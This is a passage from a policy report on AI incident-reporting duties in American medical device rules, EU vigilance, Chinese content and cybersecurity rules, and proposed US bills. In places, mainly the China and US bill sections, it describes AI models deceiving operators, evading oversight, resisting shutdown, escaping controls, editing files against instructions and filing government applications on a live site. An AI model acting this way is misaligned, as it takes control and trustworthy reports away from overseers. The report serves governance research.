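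The parked car might instead be a delivery company's van, whose driver backs it into the robotaxi while the robotaxi is waiting to pull out. If this causes $600 of damage and nobody is hurt, the robotaxi company does not have to report the crash to either authority. If the van cracks a sensor that costs $3,000 to replace, the company must report the crash to both. If the vehicle that scraped the door had been a private car with Level 2 assistance, its manufacturer would have had to report the crash only after the woman went to hospital, only to NHTSA, and only if someone told the manufacturer that the system had been on.

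## Reporting harm from medical devices that contain AI

Unlike NHTSA's crash order, which was written for automated vehicles, the American rule on reporting harm from medical devices treats software that reads scans like any other device. The rule, Part 803 of Title 21 of the federal regulations, dates from 1995. By August 2024 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 950 devices that it lists as containing AI (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). The rule applies only to products that are legally medical devices, so it doesn't normally cover a general chatbot that somebody asks about chest pain.

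### Who must report

The duties depend on who is reporting, as the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out.

| Who | Event | Report goes to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Event that needs remedial action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has designated | FDA | 5 work days |
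| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Malfunction, as above | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
| Hospital | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
| Hospital | Malfunction without death or serious injury | No duty | None |

Nursing homes and outpatient clinics have the same duties as hospitals, but physicians' offices have none. Since 2018, some manufacturers have been able to send quarterly summaries of malfunctions instead of individual reports.

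A death or serious injury is reportable if the device "may have caused or contributed to" it. User error counts as a contribution, so the duty still applies when a doctor makes a mistake in using an AI tool. Filing a report is not an admission that the device was at fault. A device malfunctions if it fails to meet its performance specifications, which include the claims in its labelling, or otherwise fails to perform as intended. The manufacturer must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt. In this respect the device rule is broader than Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which requires actual harm.

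The deadlines run from when the company or hospital "becomes aware" of a reportable event, which under *21 CFR Part 803* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) means that an employee has information that reasonably suggests one has occurred. Any employee of a manufacturer counts, including helpline staff, but at a hospital only medical personnel count. A hospital data analyst who notices that a tool's accuracy is falling therefore probably doesn't start the deadline. The information can come from any source, including the medical literature, as the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, specifies for importers.

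### Why AI errors fit the rule badly

When software misses a tumour, the failure is harder to notice than a stopped infusion pump, because the result looks just like a healthy patient's. Babic and colleagues describe a patient whose heart analysis, by the company HeartFlow, came back negative in January 2019. The error was discovered only after the patient developed serious chest pain and had another scan. HeartFlow then traced the error to one of its analysts, not its software, but a reader of the database could not have guessed this from the event's label, "Injury".

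Some errors exist only across a group of patients. If a tool gives a patient an 80 percent chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the tool may still be right, because one in five patients with that score should be healthy. But if it gives a hundred patients an 80 percent chance each and only 30 are ill, something is wrong. Babic and colleagues use this example to show that a system built on reports of single events will miss many of the faults that matter most in AI.

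A doctor usually decides whether to act on the output, which is supposed to catch errors but also hides them. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026) summarises a controlled experiment in which 19 surgeons saw AI suggestions for where to cut. They accepted 61 percent of the incorrect suggestions (43 of 71) and 77 percent of the correct ones. The experiment was small, but it suggests that doctors adopt many AI errors as their own decisions, and the patient's notes may then record only the doctor's decision. Doctors who distrust a tool may stop looking at it, and they are unlikely to report that either.

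The hardest case is drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients, equipment or medical practice change. If a tool's sensitivity (the share of real cases that it finds) has fallen well below the figure on its label, the tool no longer meets its specifications, and that is a malfunction. Babic and colleagues therefore seem to overstate slightly when they write that there is currently no way to report drift because it is not an adverse event. But somebody has to measure the fall and have a figure to compare it with. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found a sensitivity figure in the public summaries of only 166 of 691 devices.

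The reporting form sorts events into malfunction, injury and death, none of which describes a tool that works well for one group of patients and badly for another. The more detailed problem codes have a category for software, but it covers ordinary programs as well as AI. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that most regulators' databases don't mark which devices contain AI. The FDA keeps a separate list of devices that contain AI, but its criteria for including a device are unclear.

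### What the public database holds

Researchers who study AI devices in the FDA's database therefore have to match devices to reports themselves, so their totals differ. Babic and colleagues found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 for a set of 823 AI devices. Lin and colleagues searched by clearance number for 691 devices cleared by July 2023 and found 489 reports, which involved only 36 of the devices. Those reports covered 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. A Reuters investigation found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025, a figure repeated in Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026).

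Most reports concern very few products. Of the 943 reports that Babic and colleagues analyzed, 594, or 63 percent, concern a bioMérieux system that identifies microbes or a blood glucose monitor from DarioHealth. This doesn't mean that either product is dangerous. Many of the Dario reports describe mistakes by users, such as testing with expired strips, and both companies may just be more diligent than others about reporting. The paper's claim that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 percent of reports, compared with about 85 percent for devices without AI, conflicts with its own breakdown by product category. The four largest categories hold only 776 reports, or 82 percent, and four devices could hardly span more than four categories.

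Few of the reports describe harm. Of the same 943, 857 were of malfunctions, 84 of injuries and two of deaths, and neither death report contained any reason to blame the device. The research review *From model failure to system harm* cites an earlier study of 266 reports, of which 16 percent described actual harm and 4 percent near misses.

It is often impossible to tell from a report whether the AI played any part. Of the AI reports that Babic and colleagues studied, 32 percent lack the date of the event and 30 percent lack the reporter's occupation, compared with 22 and 13 percent for devices in general. The location is missing from all of the AI reports, but it is also missing from 90 percent of all device reports. Manufacturers sometimes asked for details and got no answer. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues,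 2026) covers 903 devices, of which 77 had at least one American report or European safety notice. For 18 of the 77, at least one problem carried the code for insufficient information.

According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the FDA received eight reports about TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, in the roughly three years before its maker, Acclarent, added AI in 2021. It has received at least 100 since. Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, replies that the reports show only that TruDi was in use when something went wrong, according to Babel. The increase is large enough to justify an investigation, but the reports can't establish whether the AI contributed to the harm, because they don't give the number of operations and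 surgeons may be using the system far more than before.

A lack of reports is also weak evidence that a device is safe. Of the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study, 22 had no matching report or notice. Lin and colleagues, using different methods, found no reports for 26 of 40 recalled devices. Some of these recalls may have followed tests by the manufacturer, which is how the system ought to work, and matching by name or number misses some reports. But a regulator that waited for reports would have had no warning of many of the faults. Reports were informative where they existed, since manufacturers had recalled 39 percent of the devices with reports and 4 percent of the rest.

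### Proposals and the FDA's recent steps

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers check whether similar patients get similar results, and file a quarterly update if they have significantly changed the training data or if the conditions of use have changed. The weakness, which they partly concede, is that a manufacturer may not know that conditions have changed. Babic and colleagues also want deaths and serious injuries investigated independently before anyone files a report. It would be better to investigate afterwards, because a regulator needs to hear of a possible danger before anyone has established its cause. Ong and colleagues want standard codes for AI devices and databases that regulators in different countries can search together.

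The FDA has mostly been asking for input. It published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025 (Healthcare Brew, 2025), and later that year it asked for comments on how to measure such devices' performance in real use. The topics included monitoring tools and the triggers for reassessing a device, according to Malek, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring.

In August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might have to repeat benchmark tests periodically, have clinicians review samples of the output and watch for declining performance. Lenz notes that this approach may require new legal powers and that the FDA has been reluctant to make such a trade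 in the past. The FDA's page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

In October the FDA made guidance on AI one of its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026). In November the head of ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, said the FDA had hired ECRI to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in hospitals. ECRI's voluntary network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026).

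None of these steps changes Part 803. Monitoring would find drift much better than individual complaints do, but unless the FDA also decides how large a decline in performance manufacturers must report, they could keep the figures to themselves.

### Device vigilance in the European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must report serious incidents, while hospitals' duties depend on national law. According to MedDeviceGuide's *Adverse-Event Reporting Compared*, a manufacturer must report once it has established, or reasonably suspects, a causal link between the device and the incident. It must do so within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, within ten days if someone died or their health unexpectedly and seriously declined, or within two days if there is a serious threat to public health. The AI Act also sets limits of 15, ten and two days, but for AI that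 is a medical device, its reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights.

The EU's definitions suit AI better than the American ones. An "incident" includes any deterioration in a device's performance, and it is serious if it might have led to death or serious harm, even if it did not. Article 88 also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could upset the balance between the device's benefits and risks. Part 803 covers trends only in a limited way, in that a manufacturer may learn from a trend analysis that it must file a five-day report.

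European reports are harder to study, however, because each country keeps its own records, and the reporting part of EUDAMED, the EU's shared database, was still unfinished when Ong and colleagues wrote. Ren and colleagues had to collect safety notices from the websites of regulators in 18 countries, and found 179 that concerned 39 of the 903 devices they studied. Manufacturers already have to report to national authorities, and EUDAMED will mainly change where they file, although Ong and colleagues suggest that reporting will become mandatory once the database is ready.

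### A worked example: a new scanner

Suppose an American hospital uses a tool that marks possible lung cancers on CT scans. Its label gives a sensitivity of 94 percent. On Monday 1 March 2027 the hospital installs a new scanner, whose images differ slightly from those the manufacturer used to train the tool, and sensitivity falls to 78 percent. The tool now misses 11 of every 50 patients with cancer instead of three, but no report is due because nobody has noticed.

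In April a radiologist spots a tumour that the tool has missed. The patient gets treatment in time, so the hospital does not have to report the miss. If the radiologist emails the manufacturer, her message counts as a complaint, and the manufacturer must evaluate it. But a tool with 94 percent sensitivity is expected to miss some tumours, and the manufacturer could reasonably conclude that this was an expected miss.

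The hospital then tests the tool on 200 confirmed cancers scanned on the new machine, and the tool detects 156. The hospital sends this result to the manufacturer on Monday 10 May. This is a reportable malfunction because the tool has clearly fallen short of its label and further missed cancers would be likely to contribute to serious harm. The report is due by Wednesday 9 June.

The manufacturer's best argument against reporting would be that the new scanner isn't among those its label lists as working with the tool, so the tool is performing as specified and the hospital is using it wrongly. This argument fails if the label doesn't specify any scanners.

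A week later, on Monday 17 May, the manufacturer's safety manager finds the same decline at 30 other hospitals and concludes that they must all stop using the tool with this scanner. Because the manufacturer needs to take remedial action to prevent a substantial risk to public health, it has five work days to report, until Monday 24 May.

On Thursday 20 May a doctor at the first hospital learns that a patient whose March scan seemed clear has advanced lung cancer. Neither the tool nor the radiologist had detected the tumour. The tool may have contributed to a serious injury, so the hospital must tell the manufacturer within ten work days, by Friday 4 June, since Memorial Day doesn't count. If the hospital tells the manufacturer on Tuesday 1 June, the manufacturer must report the case to the FDA by Thursday 1 July. If the patient had died of the cancer, the hospital would also have had to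 report directly to the FDA.

If the first hospital had been in Munich, its check of 200 scans would probably have shown a serious incident already, because the missed tumours might have led to serious harm. The manufacturer would have had until Tuesday 25 May to report it. But in both places the deadline depends on that check, and Part 803 doesn't require a hospital to do one.

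## Reporting incidents and unlawful content in China

China has no single law on AI incidents. Companies there have reporting duties under rules on online content, which cover what an AI service produces, and rules on cybersecurity, which cover damage to networks and data. One faulty update to a chatbot can fall under both sets of rules.

| Rules | In force since | What makes a report due | Deadline |
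|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Unlawful information | None fixed |
| Deep synthesis | January 2023 | Unlawful or "unhealthy" information | "Promptly" |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Unlawful content, or users' illegal activities | None fixed |
| Network data security | January 2025 | Security flaws that endanger national security or the public interest | 24 hours |
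| Cybersecurity incident reporting | November 2025 | Incidents graded "relatively major" or worse | 1, 2 or 4 hours |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended | January 2026 | Incidents, data leaks and prohibited content | Left to other rules |
| Human-like companion services | July 2026 | No duty to report an incident | None |

### Unlawful content

The main duty is in Article 14 of the 2023 measures on generative AI, which AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reproduces in English. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model (for example, by further training) and report to the authorities. If it finds someone using the service for illegal activities, it must warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep the records and report that too. The main authority is the Cyberspace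 Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, which has an office in each province.

The measures apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. This includes companies that offer a model through a programming interface, so a model developer and the company whose app uses the model may both have to report the same output. Companies that only use a model in-house, or research one without releasing it, have no such duty.

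Two older sets of rules impose similar duties. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a lawyers' overview of Chinese AI regulation (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), the rules on recommendation algorithms cover software that selects or ranks what people see, such as video feeds and search results, and the rules on "deep synthesis" cover AI-generated text, speech, music, images and virtual people. The deep synthesis rules therefore apply to most chatbots as well.

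Unlike the 2023 measures, the deep synthesis rules also require reports of "unhealthy" information, which includes sensational headlines and celebrity scandal. Presumably few chatbot companies report all of it. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, an official technical document supporting the 2023 measures, identifies 11 types of illegal and 9 types of unhealthy information in the underlying rules, but focuses on 29 safety risks of its own.

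The generative AI measures set no minimum number of outputs or users, so on a literal reading even one unlawful sentence must be reported. They also don't settle whether a provider has "discovered" illegal content when its filter blocks an answer before the user sees it. A service with millions of users would block such answers constantly, and a report on each would be useless to the CAC. Providers presumably report the cases they think the CAC would want to know about.

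### Companion chatbots

Since 15 July 2026, China has had separate rules for AI services that imitate a person and offer continuing emotional interaction. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Китай ужесточает контроль над ИИ* (2026) reports that some of the largest developers began switching off their AI characters before the rules took effect.

The final rules on human-like interactive AI services contain no duty to report an incident, although the draft had one. Article 23 of the draft, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), required a provider that found a major safety hazard involving a user to restrict that user's service, keep records and tell the authorities. Article 24 of the final text, which City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates into Japanese, concerns major risks in the service itself. It requires the provider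 to limit or suspend the service and keep records, but not to tell anyone.

If a user is clearly about to attempt suicide, the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. This seems better than the draft, under which a company might have had to report its most troubled users to the state. But the CAC lost an early source of information about dangerous products. It still gets some of that information through safety assessments, which providers must submit when they launch a service, when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, or when a risk may affect national security or the public interest.

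The companion rules supplement the older ones (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). They prohibit content that encourages suicide, so a companion that produces it has probably also produced illegal content under the 2023 measures, which the provider would have to report.

The fines in the companion rules are low. Where no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or about $1,500 to $15,000. The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. Authorities can also order the service to stop, which would cost a large company far more.

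### How a content trigger differs

A provider can find unlawful content in its own records without learning whether it harmed anyone. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison, the provider must report it even if nobody has used the recipe.

But a reporting duty triggered by unlawful content misses failures that produce none. For example, no Chinese rule clearly requires a report when a model deceives its developer, as California's law sometimes does. The closest rule is in the *网络数据安全管理条例*, the State Council's regulations on network data, under which companies must report a security defect in a product or service within 24 hours if it endangers national security or the public interest. A regulator could perhaps treat a model's deception as such a defect, though the drafters were more likely thinking of ordinary software flaws.

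The trigger for reporting also depends on what the state prohibits, so critics regard the duties as part of China's censorship system. The text of the 2023 measures supports this view. Article 4 lists prohibited content, beginning with incitement to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, and includes content that harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. These terms are vague enough that a cautious company will block and report more than it has to.

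The stated aims are wider, and include the healthy development of generative AI, national security, the public interest and citizens' rights (Article 1). The list in Article 4 also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, some of which many democracies restrict too. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that an official AI safety framework reflects both the Communist Party's interest in controlling content and concern about losing control of AI.

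The same duties serve both purposes, but the critics' case is strongest on the duty to report users. Reporting that a model gives out bomb-making instructions can help make it safer, while reporting that someone asked it for a banned political essay mainly helps the authorities find that person.

### Cybersecurity incidents

Since 2017, when the version in DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018) took effect, the Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to report security incidents, leaks of personal data, and prohibited information that their users publish. Operators must also tell the people affected by a leak. The amended version, in force since 1 January 2026, raises the maximum fine for the most serious violations to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). It also adds an article on AI that promises support for research and stronger safety supervision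 but creates no separate duty to report AI incidents.

In September 2025, the CAC issued measures that set out the procedure for reporting security incidents. China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* is an English translation. According to China Briefing's *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1*, the duty to report already existed, but the measures clarified the chain of command and the timelines. The measures apply to domestic and foreign companies that build or operate networks in China, or provide services through them.

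An incident is an event that harms a network, an information system or data and has an adverse effect on the country, society or the economy. Attacks, human error, software flaws and natural disasters can all cause one. The definition doesn't mention AI, but an AI agent that deleted a large company's customer records would meet it if the damage were serious enough.

The measures divide incidents into four grades: general, relatively major, major and particularly major. General incidents do not have to be reported. China Law Library translates the top three grades as "major", "critical" and "significantly critical", so an incident it calls "major" is called "relatively major" elsewhere.

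A leak of more than a million people's personal information counts as a "relatively major" incident, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). In the 2023 draft of the grading guidelines, *网络安全事件分级指南*, the top grade included leaks affecting more than 100 million people, direct losses above 100 million yuan and a complete failure of critical infrastructure for six hours. The draft also covered the spread of unlawful content, but only if someone had hacked a website or platform to publish it.

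| Who runs the affected system | Who receives the report | Deadline | Time for the recipient to pass on the worst incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical infrastructure | The department responsible for the sector, and the police | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| Central government bodies and their affiliates | Their own cyberspace office | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Everyone else | The CAC's provincial office | 4 hours | 1 hour |

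DLA Piper's *New stricter and 4 hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025) explains that the company's deadline runs from when it becomes aware of the incident. The company must also grade the incident within that time. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come Into Effect* (2025) states that the 30-minute limit applies to the authority, not the company. Chinese officials therefore have to act quickly too, which NHTSA often failed to do under its old one-day deadline. The company must also meet any stricter requirements set by its sector's regulator, and tell the police immediately if it suspects a crime.

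The report has eight parts:

- the organisation and the systems involved;
- when and where the incident happened, its effects and what the company has done about it, including any ransom demand;
- how it may develop;
- its probable cause;
- leads for investigators, such as the attacker, the method and the flaw;
- planned measures and requests for help;
- how the company has preserved the scene;
- anything else the authorities require.

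This form suits a break-in better than a faulty model, since nothing on it asks about training, outputs or safeguards.

If the company can't yet judge the incident's cause, effects or likely development, it may send the first two parts and add the rest within 24 hours. It must report important new findings at once. It must also send a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident, covering the cause, the harm, who was responsible, the corrections and the lessons learned.

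Companies' contracts with outside security and maintenance providers must also require those providers to tell them about incidents. Anyone else can report an incident through the 12387 hotline. Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China* recommends round-the-clock monitoring and a named person with authority to report, which seems unavoidable with a four-hour deadline.

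A company that breaks the rules faces penalties under the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes. The penalties are heavier, for both the company and the individuals responsible, if a late, incomplete or false report causes serious harm. Authorities may reduce or waive the penalties if the company took reasonable precautions, responded properly and reported as required. This safe harbour is weak because honest reporting alone doesn't qualify a company for it, and authorities don't have to grant it.

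### A worked example: a bad update

Suppose a company in Hangzhou updates its public chatbot overnight, and the next morning a moderator finds that it now writes essays in favour of Taiwanese independence for anyone who asks. Chinese law treats this as inciting separatism. The company must block and remove the essays, correct the model and report to the CAC's provincial office. The report has no fixed deadline in hours, but the deep synthesis rules require it to be prompt, so the company should file the same day. If one user ordered 200 essays to post under false names, the company must also restrict that user's account, keep the records and report the user.

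At 10.15 a.m. an engineer notices that the update is showing some users other people's chats. By 11 a.m. the logs show that it has exposed the names, phone numbers and conversations of 1.2 million people. The leak is above the one-million threshold and the company doesn't run critical infrastructure, so it has four hours to report. The measures count from when the company becomes aware of the incident, not of its grade, so the safe deadline is 2.15 p.m., though the company could argue that it became aware only at 11 a.m., when it learned the number.

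At 2 p.m. the company sends the first two parts of the report, and on Thursday morning it sends the rest. It must also tell the affected users about the leak. If it resolves the incident on Friday 16 April, its full analysis is due by Sunday 16 May. If the update had exposed only 800,000 people, that number would not have triggered the four-hour deadline, but the company would still have had to report the leak promptly under the Cybersecurity Law.

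The essays don't belong in the incident report, since nobody tampered with the system and the essays damaged no network or data. If a hacker had rewritten the chatbot's instructions to produce them, the company would have had to call the police, and the spread of the essays might itself have been a reportable incident. Reporting the leak promptly may earn the company leniency for the leak but not for the essays, because only the incident measures contain a leniency clause.

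### Enforcement and frontier risks

The CAC enforces the content rules mainly through campaigns. In a campaign against AI misuse, authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items by September 2026 and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation of real people and content that harms children. The CAC said the companies behind the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training data and outputs. These enforcement figures don't show how often companies report their own failures.

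A draft revision of the general rules on internet services would also require platforms to tell the authorities when views, comments or complaints about abusive material rise sharply, according to CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026). The public could comment until 2 August 2026.

Official documents on frontier risks express more concern about AI than the binding rules do. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its development could exceed people's ability to predict and control it. The framework has a separate appendix on managing the risks of agents. Companies are also expected to have emergency procedures for detecting, locating and handling problems, according to CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

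The framework is non-binding guidance, but Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in CCTV News' *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), said that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. A company without emergency procedures might therefore find it harder to argue for leniency after an incident.

China could also extend its general system for handling disasters, known as "One Plan, Three Systems", to AI. The system combines emergency plans with standing institutions, procedures and laws. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes it as a foundation for dealing with AI-assisted weapons and loss of control. However, the newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledges the risk of loss of control but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority because it considers it unlikely in the near term.

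For now, a Chinese company whose agent escapes its controls and badly damages a network has at most four hours to report the incident. If engineers stop the agent before it does any damage, the company apparently does not have to report the escape unless the authorities treat it as a security defect.

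## Places without a binding duty: proposals and voluntary schemes

An American company whose agent escaped its controls and damaged a network might not have to report the incident to the federal government. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no federal law that generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models before it does concrete harm. A listed company must still tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and every state requires notice of certain data leaks. But a developer that sees alarming behaviour in testing, with no leak and no effect on investors or customers, has no clear duty to disclose it.

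In *Message Incoming* (2024), Croxton, Robusto and colleagues urged Congress to set up a voluntary hub for AI incident reports. Since June 2026, members of the House of Representatives have gone further, proposing four versions of a mandatory duty to report.

| Proposal | What triggers a report | Deadline and recipient | Effect on state reporting laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Evasion of oversight, theft of weights, dangerous capabilities, some near misses | 7 days, to the Secretary of Commerce | None | Introduced 25 June 2026 |
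| Great American AI Act | Critical safety incidents | 15 days | Displaced for three years | Discussion draft, 4 June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Critical safety incidents, mostly without any need for injury | 72 hours, to a new under secretary of commerce | Displaced with no end date | Introduced 23 July 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Bill text not yet published | Bill text not yet published | States may go further | Outline, 19 November 2026 |

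None of these bills seems to have come to a vote. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs.

### The bill on dangerous behaviour

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), sponsored by Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require reports in the widest range of circumstances. A developer would have to report a model that tries to evade human oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards or resist shutdown. The report would be due within seven days after the developer knows of the behaviour or reasonably believes it happened, and sooner if serious harm is imminent or under way.

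Some of the reportable items are capabilities, not events. A developer would have to report that a model could materially help someone attack critical infrastructure or build a biological weapon, even if nobody has used it that way. Some models have already hacked into companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, as Merken and Scarcella note, so developers might have to file a report on nearly every new leading model. The sponsor may want this, but it is closer to registering dangerous models than to reporting incidents. The clause on evading oversight has no threshold of seriousness, so an agent that ignores an instruction not to edit a file has arguably circumvented a safeguard and would have to be reported.

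The bill exempts behaviour that a developer provokes in a test, but only if the test was designed to provoke it, the model is not in production use and the behaviour doesn't indicate what the model would do in real use. The last condition is a good one, because regulators most need to hear about tests that show how a model is likely to behave with customers.

The clause on near misses covers serious harm that was reasonably likely and that only luck prevented, for example because the user lacked the skill to follow the model's instructions. It doesn't apply if the developer's own safeguards stopped the harm. This keeps the number of reports down, but it also leaves out cases where a safeguard barely worked, which are worth knowing about.

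The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules designating the models and companies covered, and no developer would have to report until it had done so. The rules could set the threshold by capability instead of computing power, so a developer could not escape the duty by training its models more efficiently.

In return, nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate or penalise that developer. The protection would have exceptions for enforcing the reporting duty and for responding to risks to national security or public safety. The second exception could cover much of what a regulator would want to do, so a cautious lawyer would probably not rely on the protection until a court had interpreted it.

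The Secretary of Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders about urgent reports within 48 hours. For non-urgent reports, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9477*, the Secretary would have to inform them within 30 days of any supplemental report. A non-urgent first report with no follow-up would apparently never have to reach them, which looks like a drafting mistake.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

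Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act in June. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have preempted for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A document from Trahan's office called this "federalizing" the three laws, although the draft did not distinguish that from preempting them. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the draft would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum.

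Seven weeks later the two sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, notes that the deadline for incident reports had fallen from 15 days to 72 hours. The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

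The bill uses the state laws' term, "critical safety incident", and their four kinds of event, but removes the requirement of death or injury from two of them, so a developer would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control of the model. The 72 hours start under the same reasonable-belief test as in Illinois. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is also the same, except that the urgent report must go to the police. As in the states, every frontier developer would have to report, but under the bill even small ones could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.

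A lot depends on the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill doesn't define. *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets it to include any model that breaks out of its test environment, and recommends that the sponsors write that interpretation into the bill. They should, because a developer could otherwise argue that it never lost control of an agent it shut down within minutes.

The report need only contain what the states require, unless the under secretary asks for more. The commentary also criticizes the bill for giving the under secretary no power to demand documents after receiving a report. Moran's bill does allow subpoenas, but only to check whether a company has complied with the reporting duty. Another weakness is that the under secretary could raise the threshold of 10^26 computing operations but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the duty to models below it.

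The FRONTIER Act's ban on state laws is narrower than the June draft's, but it never expires. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still regulate companies that use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The word "new" leaves some room to argue that laws already in force would survive, though the sponsors clearly intend otherwise.

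On incident reporting, the public would mostly benefit from the exchange at first. The three states would lose duties that rarely apply unless somebody is hurt, and the country would gain one that usually applies earlier. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and could sue to enforce the duty. But the ban covers incidents involving any AI model, while the federal duty covers only frontier models, so no federal law would require developers to report incidents involving smaller models, and states could do so only under the carve-outs.

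### Bills that let states go further

The SAFE AI Act would set a federal minimum (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would require frontier developers to report incidents, have safety frameworks and be more transparent, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican from Utah, are still asking for comments on the text.

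A federal floor would preserve the three state laws and let other states adopt stricter ones. But a developer might then have to send several differently worded reports about one incident within the same three days, unless the states designated the federal rules as a substitute for their own.

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could forestall stronger regulation later.

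### The White House demand

The executive branch has moved faster than Congress, with less legal authority. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, demanded that AI companies "immediately" disclose any incident with their models and repair the harm quickly. Anthropic had just disclosed that a model it was testing had filed visa applications on a live government website. A few days later, the task force told Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

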